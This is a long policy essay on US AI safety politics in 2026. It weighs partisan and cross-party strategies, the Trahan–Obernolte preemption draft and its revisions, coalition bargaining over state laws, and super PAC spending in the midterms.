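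A better argument for writing such a bill now is that advocates should have something ambitious ready for the aftermath of a larger accident. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) made this argument, with the PATRIOT Act and the CARES Act as models, and found the bill far more ambitious than any other AI safety bill before Congress. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks, with a Senate vote of 98 to 1, and the CARES Act early in the Covid pandemic, with a Senate vote of 96 to 0. If AI follows that pattern, one party may draft the most important law, but it will pass with votes from both.

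### Safety as a fight against corporate power

*I was Zohran’s campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), posted on LessWrong eleven days after the midterms, makes the populist case. themayadecline managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up in June 2026 to counter industry groups such as Leading the Future. According to Gage, Guardrails Alliance gets its money from teachers' unions and people who work in AI.

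The post argues that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction, such as a pause or a ban, will also reduce the labs' profits. Anthropic has now sold shares to the public and exists to make profits like any other company, and the post says its reputation as the good lab is probably just branding. It concludes that advocates should not expect OpenAI or Anthropic to be an ally once Congress considers serious limits. It also expects the struggle to last decades, well past the first law. It counts rules about chatbots in schools or lost jobs as part of the same struggle, because they also cost the companies money and address harms that leave society less able to withstand a catastrophe.

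Its claim about profits holds for strong rules but not for mild ones. For a lab with revenue of $50bn, audits at $5m a year would take 0.01% of revenue. If the government delayed a new model that would have raised revenue by a fifth, a three-month delay would cost the lab $2.5bn, or 500 times as much as the audits. A company could sincerely support audits and still fight the power to delay, so advocates should learn what a lab thinks about delays before trusting its support for audits. A rule that binds every lab still costs each of them less than stopping alone, which may be why rival chief executives could call for a slowdown together in September.

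The reverse inference, that a rule that hurts the companies makes people safer, is weaker. In June 2026 Sanders introduced a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a public wealth fund. The tax would cost the labs a great deal but would not restrict what they train.

Voters may not separate these worries as neatly as advocates do. A congressional candidate in southern Virginia had planned to say nothing about AI for the first few months, but people asked about it at every event in the first week. Parents worried about addiction and self-harm, and a 73-year-old watermelon grower thought rogue bots might "kill us all". The candidate, who told the story in The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, had studied technology policy at Stanford and probably heard more about AI than most candidates would have. The article also blamed both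 parties for offering voters so little.

The populist coalition may still not give safety much weight. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban new data centers until Congress had made AI safe, shared out its economic gains and protected electricity customers. Sanders talked at length about extinction at the launch. Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for immigration raids, deepfakes and electricity bills, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. The article called safety a "very junior partner" in the coalition. A Sanders adviser had also accused established safety groups of being too cosy with AI development. The article nonetheless suggested that populism might be the only way to get fears of extinction heard.

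Some likely allies don't believe AI could cause human extinction. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* noted that some critics dismiss talk of extinction as industry hype, and that people who defeat a data center near their homes may lose interest in wider questions about AI. When Sanders listed voters' worries for NPR after the election, he named jobs, privacy, children's mental health and democracy.

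Populists do have a way to pressure politicians that most safety groups lack. In *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, Gold (2026) reported in October on a letter in which a group called Guardrails Action threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who would not commit to safety regulation. Democrats in safe seats have to take that threat seriously because progressive activists vote in primaries, but most Republicans can ignore it.

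### Whether partisan allies put off the other side

The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, disputed the fear that partisan groups would turn the right against AI safety. He argued that a politician who takes up a really popular issue gains support without making the issue less popular. For example, he wrote, Trump backed down on tariffs and on his immigration operation in Minneapolis under intense partisan criticism because both policies were unpopular. He also pointed to Republican attacks on Joe Biden over the border, which did not make Biden want a looser one, and to Sanders's opposition to Flock, whose cameras read licence plates for the police. Many right-wing accounts on X replied that Sanders was awful but right.

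The evidence from tariffs only partly supports his argument. Trump suspended most of his new tariffs in April 2025, a week after announcing them, but the immediate cause was a sell-off in government bonds. His exemptions for coffee, beef and bananas that November fit the argument better, since they came days after Democrats had won state elections by campaigning on the cost of living. Democratic criticism may have helped to move Trump, but it didn't bring the two parties' voters together, as Republican voters mostly continued to support tariffs.

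Tariffs are also a poor guide to AI because investors wanted Trump to retreat on tariffs, whereas AI shares fell around the world in September 2026 after the heads of the labs called for a slowdown. Lovely himself expects it to be exceedingly hard to get Trump to do something he thinks will hurt the stock market.

After federal agents shot dead two residents in Minneapolis, some Republican senators joined in criticizing the operation before Trump wound it down, so the case was not purely partisan.

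Biden did move towards his critics on the border, where tighter controls were popular. In June 2024, after more than three years of Republican attacks, he issued an executive order that sharply restricted asylum claims. But partisan conflict had also blocked legislation. Four months earlier, Senate Republicans had abandoned a border bill that one of their own members, James Lankford, had negotiated with Democrats. Trump, who was campaigning on the border, had opposed it.

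Lovely's examples are therefore more encouraging for someone who wants a president to act than for someone who needs Republican senators to vote for a statute. Lovely mainly wants presidential action, and he thinks Trump may be the only person who could bring about a freeze on his own.

His argument also depends on voters caring about AI the way they care about prices and immigration. In September, AI was still well down David Shor's list of issues. The people who care most about it are also not the people Trump listens to. MeriTalk reported that in the NBC exit poll, 65% of Democrats called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, compared with 39% of Republicans.

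Verasight's test offers weak evidence on the other side, since naming Sanders seemed to reduce Republican support for his stock plan. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* gives a different reason to worry. It argues that persuadable Republicans came to see the climate change cause as part of a package they disliked. It describes bipartisanship as an unstable equilibrium that opponents will try to upset and that takes continuous effort to maintain. If this is right, partisans do little harm by campaigning only for AI safety, but a lot by tying it to their party's whole programme. Sanders's stock plan, which included public ownership, was much closer to the latter.

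Lovely doesn't want advocates to choose a side. He thinks money for right-wing groups concerned about AI is "great for all the same reasons", and that groups rarely refuse money just because the donor also funds the other side. He allows for exceptions when the donor is a famous partisan, like George Soros on the left or Charles Koch on the right.

Safety donors may already be such an exception on the right. Humans First, a group that opposes the AI industry in conservative language, got Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck to sign its founding document. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* then attacked it as a front that effective altruists had built to infiltrate the right, and David Sacks made a similar accusation on X. The Dossier is a hostile source, and its account doesn't show that the conservatives who joined were insincere. But the attack targeted the group's origins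 and funding rather than its arguments, and donors who want to help conservatives should expect similar attacks.

### The case for working through Republicans

Each argument for working through Democrats has a Republican counterpart, starting with the presidency, which Republicans hold until January 2029. A president who proposed AI rules himself would remove the threat of a veto and make it politically safe for Republican senators to vote yes. Republican rules might also last longer, because Democrats are more willing to regulate AI and would have little reason to repeal safety rules just because Republicans wrote them. Republicans do have reason to repeal rules written by Democrats, as Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI showed.

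A conservative can also make concessions abroad that would ruin a liberal politically. Sanders made this point when he unveiled his ban, praising Ronald Reagan, whom he called an "arch-conservative", for negotiating a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The Senate approved that treaty in 1988 by 93 to 5. If a slowdown requires a deal with China, a Republican president could probably win Republican support for it more easily than a Democrat could.

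Some AI safety advocates argue that if the cause has to become partisan, it should lean right. They say conservative policies would impose less on people who doubt the danger, and so do less harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

AI safety advocates have potential allies among conservatives. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, from the summer of 2026, identified three camps. One was a group of sceptics, mostly from the religious and populist right, that included Josh Hawley and the governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. They fear for jobs and families and worry about a tiny elite holding so much power, concerns close to those of left-wing populists. Two days after Trump called the danger from AI a hoax, Nicastro (2026) wrote in the same magazine, in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, that the need for a political response was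 becoming more urgent.

Conservatives also have their own policy to offer. Hawley's AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue when a developer's carelessness harmed them. Liability relies on private lawsuits rather than a new regulator, so it suits Republicans who distrust agencies. It works less well for catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage and a lawsuit comes after the harm. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected that such duties would take time and money from the race for AI dominance, and many Republicans in Congress agree.

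Hawley's partner on that bill was Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and he has worked with Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, on others. So even the leading Republican sceptic works with both parties. Republicans couldn't pass a bill alone in the next Congress. Even if all 44 Republican senators backed it, it would need 16 Democrats to reach 60 votes, and Democrats will decide which bills get a vote. The magazine conceded that the sceptics' proposals are sometimes vague, particularly on jobs. Gage recorded that most of the Republicans whom Public First's network supported in November lost. For the next two years, working through Republicans is mainly a way to find co-sponsors and perhaps get a presidential signature. It might achieve more from 2028, when Republicans choose a successor to Trump who may not share his view of AI.

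### What a party asks in return

The movement against abortion is probably the clearest American example of a cause that joined one party and won. From about 1980 it worked mainly through Republicans. It concentrated on state laws and judges, and never got Congress to pass a national ban. In 2022, a Supreme Court with three Trump appointees overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had protected abortion nationwide.

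The anti-abortion movement's example is encouraging and discouraging for AI safety advocates. It supports the old argument that a party faction offers more than votes in Congress, because activists won through courts and state legislatures that a divided Congress could not stop. But the victory took more than four decades, and the movement's allies in the other party nearly disappeared. In 2009, 64 House Democrats voted to restrict abortion coverage in the health insurance bill. In 2021, only one voted against a bill to protect abortion rights nationally. Advocates who expect dangerous AI within a few years can't wait decades, and losing the other party's votes would hurt them much sooner.

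A party also expects its allies to help on other issues. Activists may ask a safety group to sign letters about immigration or taxes, and a refusal can look like disloyalty. The group can decline and lose influence, or sign and confirm the other party's suspicion that it is partisan. Small groups are in a weaker position because the party can do without them. Safety groups can limit the damage by endorsing bills rather than politicians, which keeps the relationship to one subject.

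### What the next majority can undo

A law passed by one party can survive after the other takes power. The Affordable Care Act survived in 2017 because three Republican senators joined the Democrats to defeat repeal by 51 votes to 49. By then about 20 million people had gained insurance, and hospitals and state budgets depended on the law's funding. But Republicans eliminated the unpopular penalty for going without insurance later that year.

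In March 2021, without a Republican vote, Democrats created monthly payments for parents that lasted only until December. Millions of families received up to $300 a month per child, but Democrats had funded the programme for only one year, and Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator, refused to support an extension.

The difference is largely that opponents of the health law needed a majority to end it, while supporters of the payments needed a majority to keep them. An AI law with no expiry date would have the same advantage as the health law, and the filibuster would also protect it. But if Democrats abolished the filibuster to pass it, the next Republican majority could repeal it with 51 Senate votes.

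An audit law would have fewer defenders than health insurance, since nobody can point to a catastrophe that an audit prevented. Its natural defenders would be the audit firms, and perhaps labs that had already paid to comply and didn't want new rivals to avoid the same cost. Advocates who distrust corporate power might be uncomfortable relying on these companies.

### Signs of failure

A single-party strategy can produce a lot of activity and still fail. If by the end of 2027 the House has passed several AI bills, the Senate has voted on none of them, and the hearings have produced no document that a state legislator or regulator could use, Democrats are collecting campaign material. If their first big AI package covers electricity prices, privacy and chatbots but leaves out audits and incident reports, the party has dropped safety from its AI agenda.

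Advocates should also watch their own advertising, because a safety group that campaigns without mentioning safety has probably begun to take its priorities from its allies. In the summer of 2026, a safety group connected to Public First ran a campaign against Lori Trahan over a draft that would have overridden many state laws. According to Leicht, the advertisements ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked the override to murders and school shootings.

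Losing existing Republican partners would be more serious than failing to find new ones. Nathaniel Moran, Ted Lieu's Republican partner on the AI Kill Switch Act, is a good person to watch. If he declines to reintroduce the bill in 2027 because of who else supports it, that would show partisan allies doing the harm Lovely thinks they don't do. If advocates worked mainly through Republicans, the equivalent sign would be contenders for the 2028 nomination repeating the word "hoax" to win over primary voters.

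## Choosing allies and deciding what to trade for a law

Groups that share only a dislike of a bill can block it together, but to pass one they have to agree on its text. In July 2025, AI safety advocates belonged to a very broad alliance that stopped Congress from banning state AI laws. When two members of the House offered them a federal audit law in June 2026, most of their allies rejected it.

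### The alliance against the moratorium

The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years and offered nothing in return. It threatened almost everyone who wanted any AI rule. The civil rights and consumer groups that signed the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) were worried about hiring, housing, healthcare, policing and financial services. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* described a campaign by the children's media group and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. Brad Carson, who leads both ARI and Public First Action, warned that the moratorium threatened rules for young people online and protections for artists. Unions and Republican governors also objected. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to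 remove the moratorium.

Leicht pointed out in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that it was easy to unite people against a ban that overrode everyone's preferred policy, but he thought it would be much harder to unite them behind a particular rule. A child-safety group, for example, has little reason to use its influence on a law about frontier models when it could have one about children.

Suppose, for illustration, that five groups rate three proposals from −5 (very bad) to +5 (very good).

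| | Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Federal audits, with a three-year freeze on state rules for building AI | Federal audits, with stricter state laws left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety group | −5 | +3 | +5 |
| Child-safety group | −5 | −1 | +1 |
| Union | −4 | −2 | +1 |
| Right-wing populists | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Industry association | +5 | +2 | −2 |

Everyone except the industry opposes the ban. The safety group and the industry would both accept audits with a freeze, but the other three groups would be giving up state powers for audits they never asked for. If the safety group takes the deal anyway, it may be alone the next time Congress considers a ban. If its support gives the audit bill a 10% chance of passing, that support is worth 0.3 points. Breaking with its allies is then a mistake if it raises the chance of a ten-year ban by more than six percentage points, since 6% of 5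 is also 0.3.

The last column suits the alliance but not the industry, and some Republican votes may depend on the industry.

### The executive order and the state laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, creating a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" also lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

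The administration could make state politicians nervous without winning in court. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. The privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, a frontier AI bill died after the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate calling it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, still unseated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

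The laws most at stake in a federal bargain are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 makes the largest frontier developers follow their published safety plans and disclose their risk assessments when they release a new model. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The RAISE Act requires similar plans but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. New York can also fine a repeat offender up to $3m. Neither law lets the state block a release. According to the Hindustan Times, both would have been bolder without opposition from Leading the Future and its allies.

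States have continued to add to these laws. In September 2026 Gavin Newsom signed two more California bills, one to designate independent organisations that will assess new frontier models and another to set up a register of AI auditors (LaCasse 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). An advocate who gives up state laws therefore also gives up any that states would have passed later.

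### The Great American AI Act

Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Obernolte was an unusually useful partner. He has a graduate degree in AI, made a fortune from video games, and has Trump's endorsement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

His party also needed a Democrat. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports free enterprise, acknowledged that preemption would require bipartisan compromise. Preemption was also the most valuable thing supporters of regulation could trade.

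The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) and *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describe what each side would have received.

| Subject | In June 2026 | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | State laws required them | Federal law would require them, with fines of up to $1m a day |
| Independent audits | Only Illinois required them | Every developer with over $500m in revenue would need a licensed auditor |
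| Government testing centre | $15m a year, no permanent legal basis | Its own statute and up to $100m a year |
| State laws on how companies develop models | Allowed | Barred for three years |
| California's rules on disclosing training data | In force | Cancelled |
| State laws on how people use AI | Allowed | Still allowed |

The gain in the first row is smaller than it looks, because all the big labs already do business in California and New York. The audits mattered more. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that auditors would check each lab every six months, with full access to its records, staff and systems. They would have to judge whether the lab's plan reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which is a harder test to pass than whether the lab follows its own plan. State attorneys general could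 ask to see the findings and take companies to court, so enforcement wouldn't depend only on Trump's Justice Department.

The bill also had weaknesses. Congress would still have had to appropriate money for the testing centre. Auditors couldn't have been sued over harm from a model they had approved, so they would have had less reason to be strict. The sponsors' summary includes no emergency power to suspend a dangerous model. Broadband Breakfast reported that the audits would expire after three years along with the freeze on state laws, although the official summary mentions an end date only for the freeze.

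The concession was a three-year freeze on state regulation of how companies build AI. Under that freeze, California probably couldn't have enacted its September law on independent assessments of frontier models. For someone who expects dangerous systems by 2029, those three years may matter most.

### Why ARI fought it

The alliance settled its position before anyone outside the negotiations could read the draft. On 21 May, Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against the big technology companies, and more than 40 other groups wrote to Trahan, asking her to leave the talks and declare publicly that she would not support any federal AI bill that preempted state law. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and Encode, which both work on severe risks, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, Greenpeace USA, and groups representing bereaved parents and survivors of trafficking.

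Even the strongest audit requirement could not have satisfied that request if it came with preemption. The letter's main examples were Massachusetts's law against sexual deepfakes and state codes for protecting children online, and the draft published two weeks later would have left most laws of that kind in place. The letter doesn't mention loss of control or weapons.

ARI's own objection was that the draft would limit future state laws. MacKenzie reports in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* that Carson said it would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into "a federal ceiling". Carson argued that states had spent two decades protecting families from technology companies while Congress stalled, and that it would be a mistake to stop them while AI was changing so fast. Fiefia was one of 203 legislators from 42 states who warned that the industry would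 use the clause in court to strike down state laws. Choices made in training affect how a chatbot treats a child, so a company could argue that a child-safety rule regulates development.

These are good reasons to oppose the draft, but ARI's advertisements made a different case. They began running in Trahan's district three days before the draft came out. *Keller on states’ rights and a bizarre AI battle* described two of them. One combined footage of 1960s civil rights protests with the claim that "AI oligarchs" wanted to roll back civil rights and that Trahan was on their side. The other played "Amazing Grace" over headlines about a chatbot and a boy's suicide. Yet the draft would have preserved state civil rights laws and product liability claims. Carson conceded in the *Boston Globe* that it kept general laws and many rules on AI already in use.

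Trahan replied that she had taken the toughest state laws and made them national. Because Trahan faced only token opposition, Keller thought the campaign could do little except alienate an ally or warn others against working with Republicans.

Many others besides ARI opposed the draft. House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026), a statement from House Democrats, rejected it the day it appeared. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, said any attempt to tie the states' hands was unacceptable, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, got more than 130 organisations to sign another letter against it, Radio Free's *130 Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) reported. Brendan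 Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on loss of control but opposed its preemption clause. The draft's supporters included two trade associations for software and technology companies, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

### Why Leicht thought rejection was costly

Leicht liked the draft but doubted that it would ever have passed. He worried more that its reception would make other politicians less willing to try unusual trades. Members of Congress who cared about frontier safety but disagreed with the unions on jobs, or with privacy groups on data, had just seen what happened to a colleague who tried one.

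In his earlier essay, Leicht also argued that safety advocates were overrating their importance in the alliance. Bills lose clauses in the last days of negotiation, usually the ones that nobody powerful will fight for. He doubted that a child-safety group would risk its own law to save an audit requirement if dropping the requirement would win the industry's support. He expected safety groups to matter less as AI became a bigger issue, because their allies' concerns about children and jobs would attract far more public attention.

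In 2025 he proposed a quiet bargain in which industry would accept narrow but strong frontier rules in return for preemption broader than those rules. He admitted that a safety group caught negotiating such a deal would lose its allies. ARI's supporters could reply that this is why they refused. Their allies had beaten one moratorium, and ARI would need them again because the White House was still asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

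### Whether waiting has paid off

The terms have improved twice since June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split their draft into 11 bills so that it would not have to go through as many as eight committees at once. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. It narrowed the limits on states to risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and explicitly protected state rules for minors. It also gave the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation.

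In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed some of the changes but complained that preemption remained and that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. The June draft had protected whistleblowers from retaliation, so this was a step back.

Then, on 19 November, after the Democrats had won Congress, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, an approach called floor preemption because federal law sets a minimum. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she had not released the full text. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, is drafting his own testing and audit bill with a federal floor. He would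 reject any bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling.

Waiting has brought a better offer on paper. ARI can take some credit for the July bill, because Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, said that input from researchers and civil society had improved it. But OpenAI had also disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days before the bill's introduction, and the November changes followed an election that ARI's advertisements in Massachusetts didn't decide. Trahan came back with a stronger bill rather than dropping the subject, which is some evidence against Leicht's fear, though he was worried about the politicians who never came forward, and they are hard to count.

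The offer has not become law, however. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but at the end of November Trahan was still rewriting the bill. A federal floor also gives the industry much less than a single national standard would, because companies could still face different rules in different states. Republicans who joined the bargain to get that standard may leave it. There would also be disputes over which state laws count as stricter. If California required faster reports and New York required more detailed ones, someone would have to decide whether each was more protective than the federal rule.

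Whether waiting was right depends mostly on how likely the June draft was to pass. In the table above, the draft is worth 3 points to the safety group and a bill with a federal floor is worth 5. If full support from safety groups had given the June draft a 10% chance, its expected value was 0.3, and waiting was right if the later bill has more than a 6% chance. If the June draft had a 30% chance, the later bill needs more than 18%. Leicht himself thought the draft was probably doomed, so it is hard to argue that rejecting it lost a law. His criticism of how ARI rejected it is stronger, since ARI could have opposed the preemption clause and praised the audits in the same advertisement.

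### One cause or a broad front

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* compares advocates who promote other causes to an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035 and keeps posting about zoning reform. Even if she is right about zoning, people will start to wonder whether the asteroid is real. The essay accepts that advocates need politics to get licensing, liability and treaties, and objects only to "hobby politics", meaning opinions on everything else. It recommends that organisations take no position outside AI safety, that prominent advocates keep their other causes to themselves, and that the movement deliberately cultivate supporters on the left and the right.

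One commenter argued that safety-minded people had kept away from the left, joined the frontier labs and become "enablers" of the race, and that a left-wing movement would have made them more suspicious of commercial motives. Another replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that doesn't work, and so rejects the safety movement's premise.

The best argument for a broad coalition is that it gives AI safety advocates more political power. Voters rank catastrophic risk low, while unions and parents' groups can fill a lawmaker's office with supporters. Left-wing populists go further and see all these groups' causes as one struggle against AI companies.

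The two positions are closer than they sound, because having allies doesn't require adopting their opinions. A safety group can oppose a moratorium alongside a teachers' union and say nothing about teachers' pay. ARI, by contrast, paid for advertisements about children and civil rights that left out catastrophic risk. This was within its purpose, since it describes its field as emerging technologies in general. Donors who give to ARI because they fear losing control of AI should know that its work is broader than that.

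Leicht would rather have several organisations with different allies. One might work with the unions, another with Republicans who worry about China, and another with moderates who like the technology industry. A promise made by one group wouldn't bind the others, and each faction could hear the case for frontier rules from someone it trusted. He accepts that the groups would sometimes fight each other in public. A lawmaker could also choose whichever group asked for least and announce that safety advocates supported the bill, a cost he doesn't dwell on.

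### The Pro-Human Assembly and Carson's two compromises

The broadest coalition so far met in Washington on 15 September 2026, when Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly. They attacked the unchecked power of technology "oligarchs" and asked for urgent laws to slow AI down. A Republican voter who distrusts Sanders might listen to Bannon, so the event could reach people that a letter from 130 mostly progressive groups couldn't.

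But the speakers hadn't agreed on a bill, and their disagreement over China would have made one difficult, because a law slowing American labs has to deal with Chinese ones too. Bannon can make it safer for Republicans in Congress to support regulation, but he can't vote for it himself.

Small requests suit a coalition like this better because members can sign on without giving anything up. That same month, ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, led more than two dozen advocates from the left and right in asking the White House to publish how it reviews frontier models, LaCasse reported.

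Carson told the Hindustan Times that to get Republican votes, advocates might have to compromise on how easily the government could shut down a model, and on whether a bill should cover only the gravest dangers, such as biological weapons, or also liability and children's use of chatbots. Making a shutdown harder would weaken the law's protection against catastrophe. Limiting the bill to the gravest dangers would sacrifice little safety, but it would remove the reasons many of the advocates' allies have for supporting it.

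That second compromise resembles the trade Trahan attempted in June, though hers also restricted the states. Parents' groups would find the compromise easier to accept if the bill left states free to protect children, as the November outline would. Carson expects every Democratic candidate for president in 2028 to favour some kind of pause, but that would be too late to help pass a law in the next two years.

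### Frontier labs as allies

AI safety advocates disagree more about allying with the labs than with any other group. The labs know more about their models than anyone else, and a Republican who fears hurting American industry will find it easier to vote for audits if the industry asks for them. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told a conference in September that disclosure and outside auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

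OpenAI has asked for more than that. On 9 September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, and that it wanted global standards even if they slowed its models' progress. But the company's president was still a major donor to Leading the Future. Advocates can welcome Lehane's position while waiting to see which bill OpenAI endorses.

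Companies that want one national rulebook are natural partners for a bargain like the June draft but poor partners for a federal floor. TechNet, which represents technology executives, called the draft a constructive starting point. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600bn by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster use of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, but it shows how much the industry believes it would gain, and therefore how much advocates could ask for in return.

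Working closely with a lab can also put off other allies. Leicht thinks a left-wing populist who wanted to warn voters about extinction would avoid any group with ties to the labs, and Anthropic's donations have already made some safety groups suspect. Lab employees may be useful allies, though. Several endorsed Sanders's ban, and Jacob Coxon did more to raise the issue than any company statement. Advocates who don't trust the labs can still defend the people who work there, for instance by getting the whistleblower protections back into Trahan's bill.

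### Signs that a coalition can only block

The simplest test of a coalition is to ask each member to name a federal bill it would vote for today. If the answers don't overlap, the coalition exists to block proposals. A long run of letters asking Congress to reject proposals suggests the same, although the groups that wrote to Trahan in May offered to help with a federal baseline that left state laws alone.

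Her November outline is close to what they asked for, so their reaction to the full text will be revealing. If most of the signers endorse it, the alliance can help pass a law. If they raise new objections, preemption was never the real obstacle, and safety advocates should stop letting the alliance decide which bargains advocates can accept. The most worrying response would be for the unions and parents' groups to stay silent, neither opposing the bill nor working to pass it.

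Advocates should also watch for allies making their own deals. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, thought the industry's best route to preemption was to attach it to a child-safety bill, because few Democrats would want to vote against one. If child-safety groups negotiate over such a bill without the AI safety groups, the alliance that protected state frontier laws in 2025 could help to override those laws. Leicht expected the best chance to pass a law to begin soon after the new Congress met and end around late 2027, when presidential candidates would gain more from campaigning on AI than from settling the issue. A coalition that is still sending letters of opposition by then will probably have missed that chance.

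## Spending money on elections

Advocates who lack enough votes in Congress can try to elect candidates who support their cause. The movement's first large attempt was Carrick Flynn's campaign for a new House seat in Oregon in 2022. Flynn had worked on AI policy but campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, provided most of the money for a super PAC that spent more than $10m supporting Flynn. Flynn came second in the Democratic primary with about 18% of the vote, half the winner's share.

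The millions spent to support the candidate, who had been unknown, drew more attention than he did. Rival Democrats complained about the outside money, and allies of the eventual winner, the state legislator Andrea Salinas, spent outside money on her behalf. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and in 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Prosecutors said some of his political donations had come from customers' deposits.

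### The crypto industry's method

Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, fared much better two years later. Crypto groups spent about $130m on the 2024 elections. They spent the most, about $40m, opposing Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and often criticised the industry. Brown lost, and Fairshake claimed credit.

The crypto industry spent money to punish a few prominent critics and gave smaller sums to allies and potential allies in both parties. Its advertisements dealt with whatever local voters cared about and mostly left crypto out. The main purpose was to deter other politicians, since $40m spent on defeating one senator is cheap if it makes fifty others cautious. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said in 2024 that being anti-crypto was a good way to end a career.

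Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs AI-friendly candidates, copied the method of the crypto super PAC Fairshake. The two groups share a spokesman, Josh Vlasto. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned advertisements about jobs and immigration that might never mention AI. But Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, pointed out that few Americans own crypto, so few had strong feelings about it, whereas anger at AI was growing faster than many people in either party had expected.

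### The networks of 2026

Leading the Future started in August 2025 to elect people who want a single, light set of federal AI rules. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm gave a combined $50m, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25m, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Its Democratic arm is called Think Big and its Republican arm American Mission.

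Public First began a few months later as a counterweight. Its Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values supports Republicans. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that the nonprofit above them, Public First Action, had raised $80m by the summer, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections, but a gift that pays for lobbying can free other donors' money for campaigns.

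The populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mostly tried to defeat candidates who had ties to the AI industry or shared its positions. They hoped other politicians would come to see AI money as a liability. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together.

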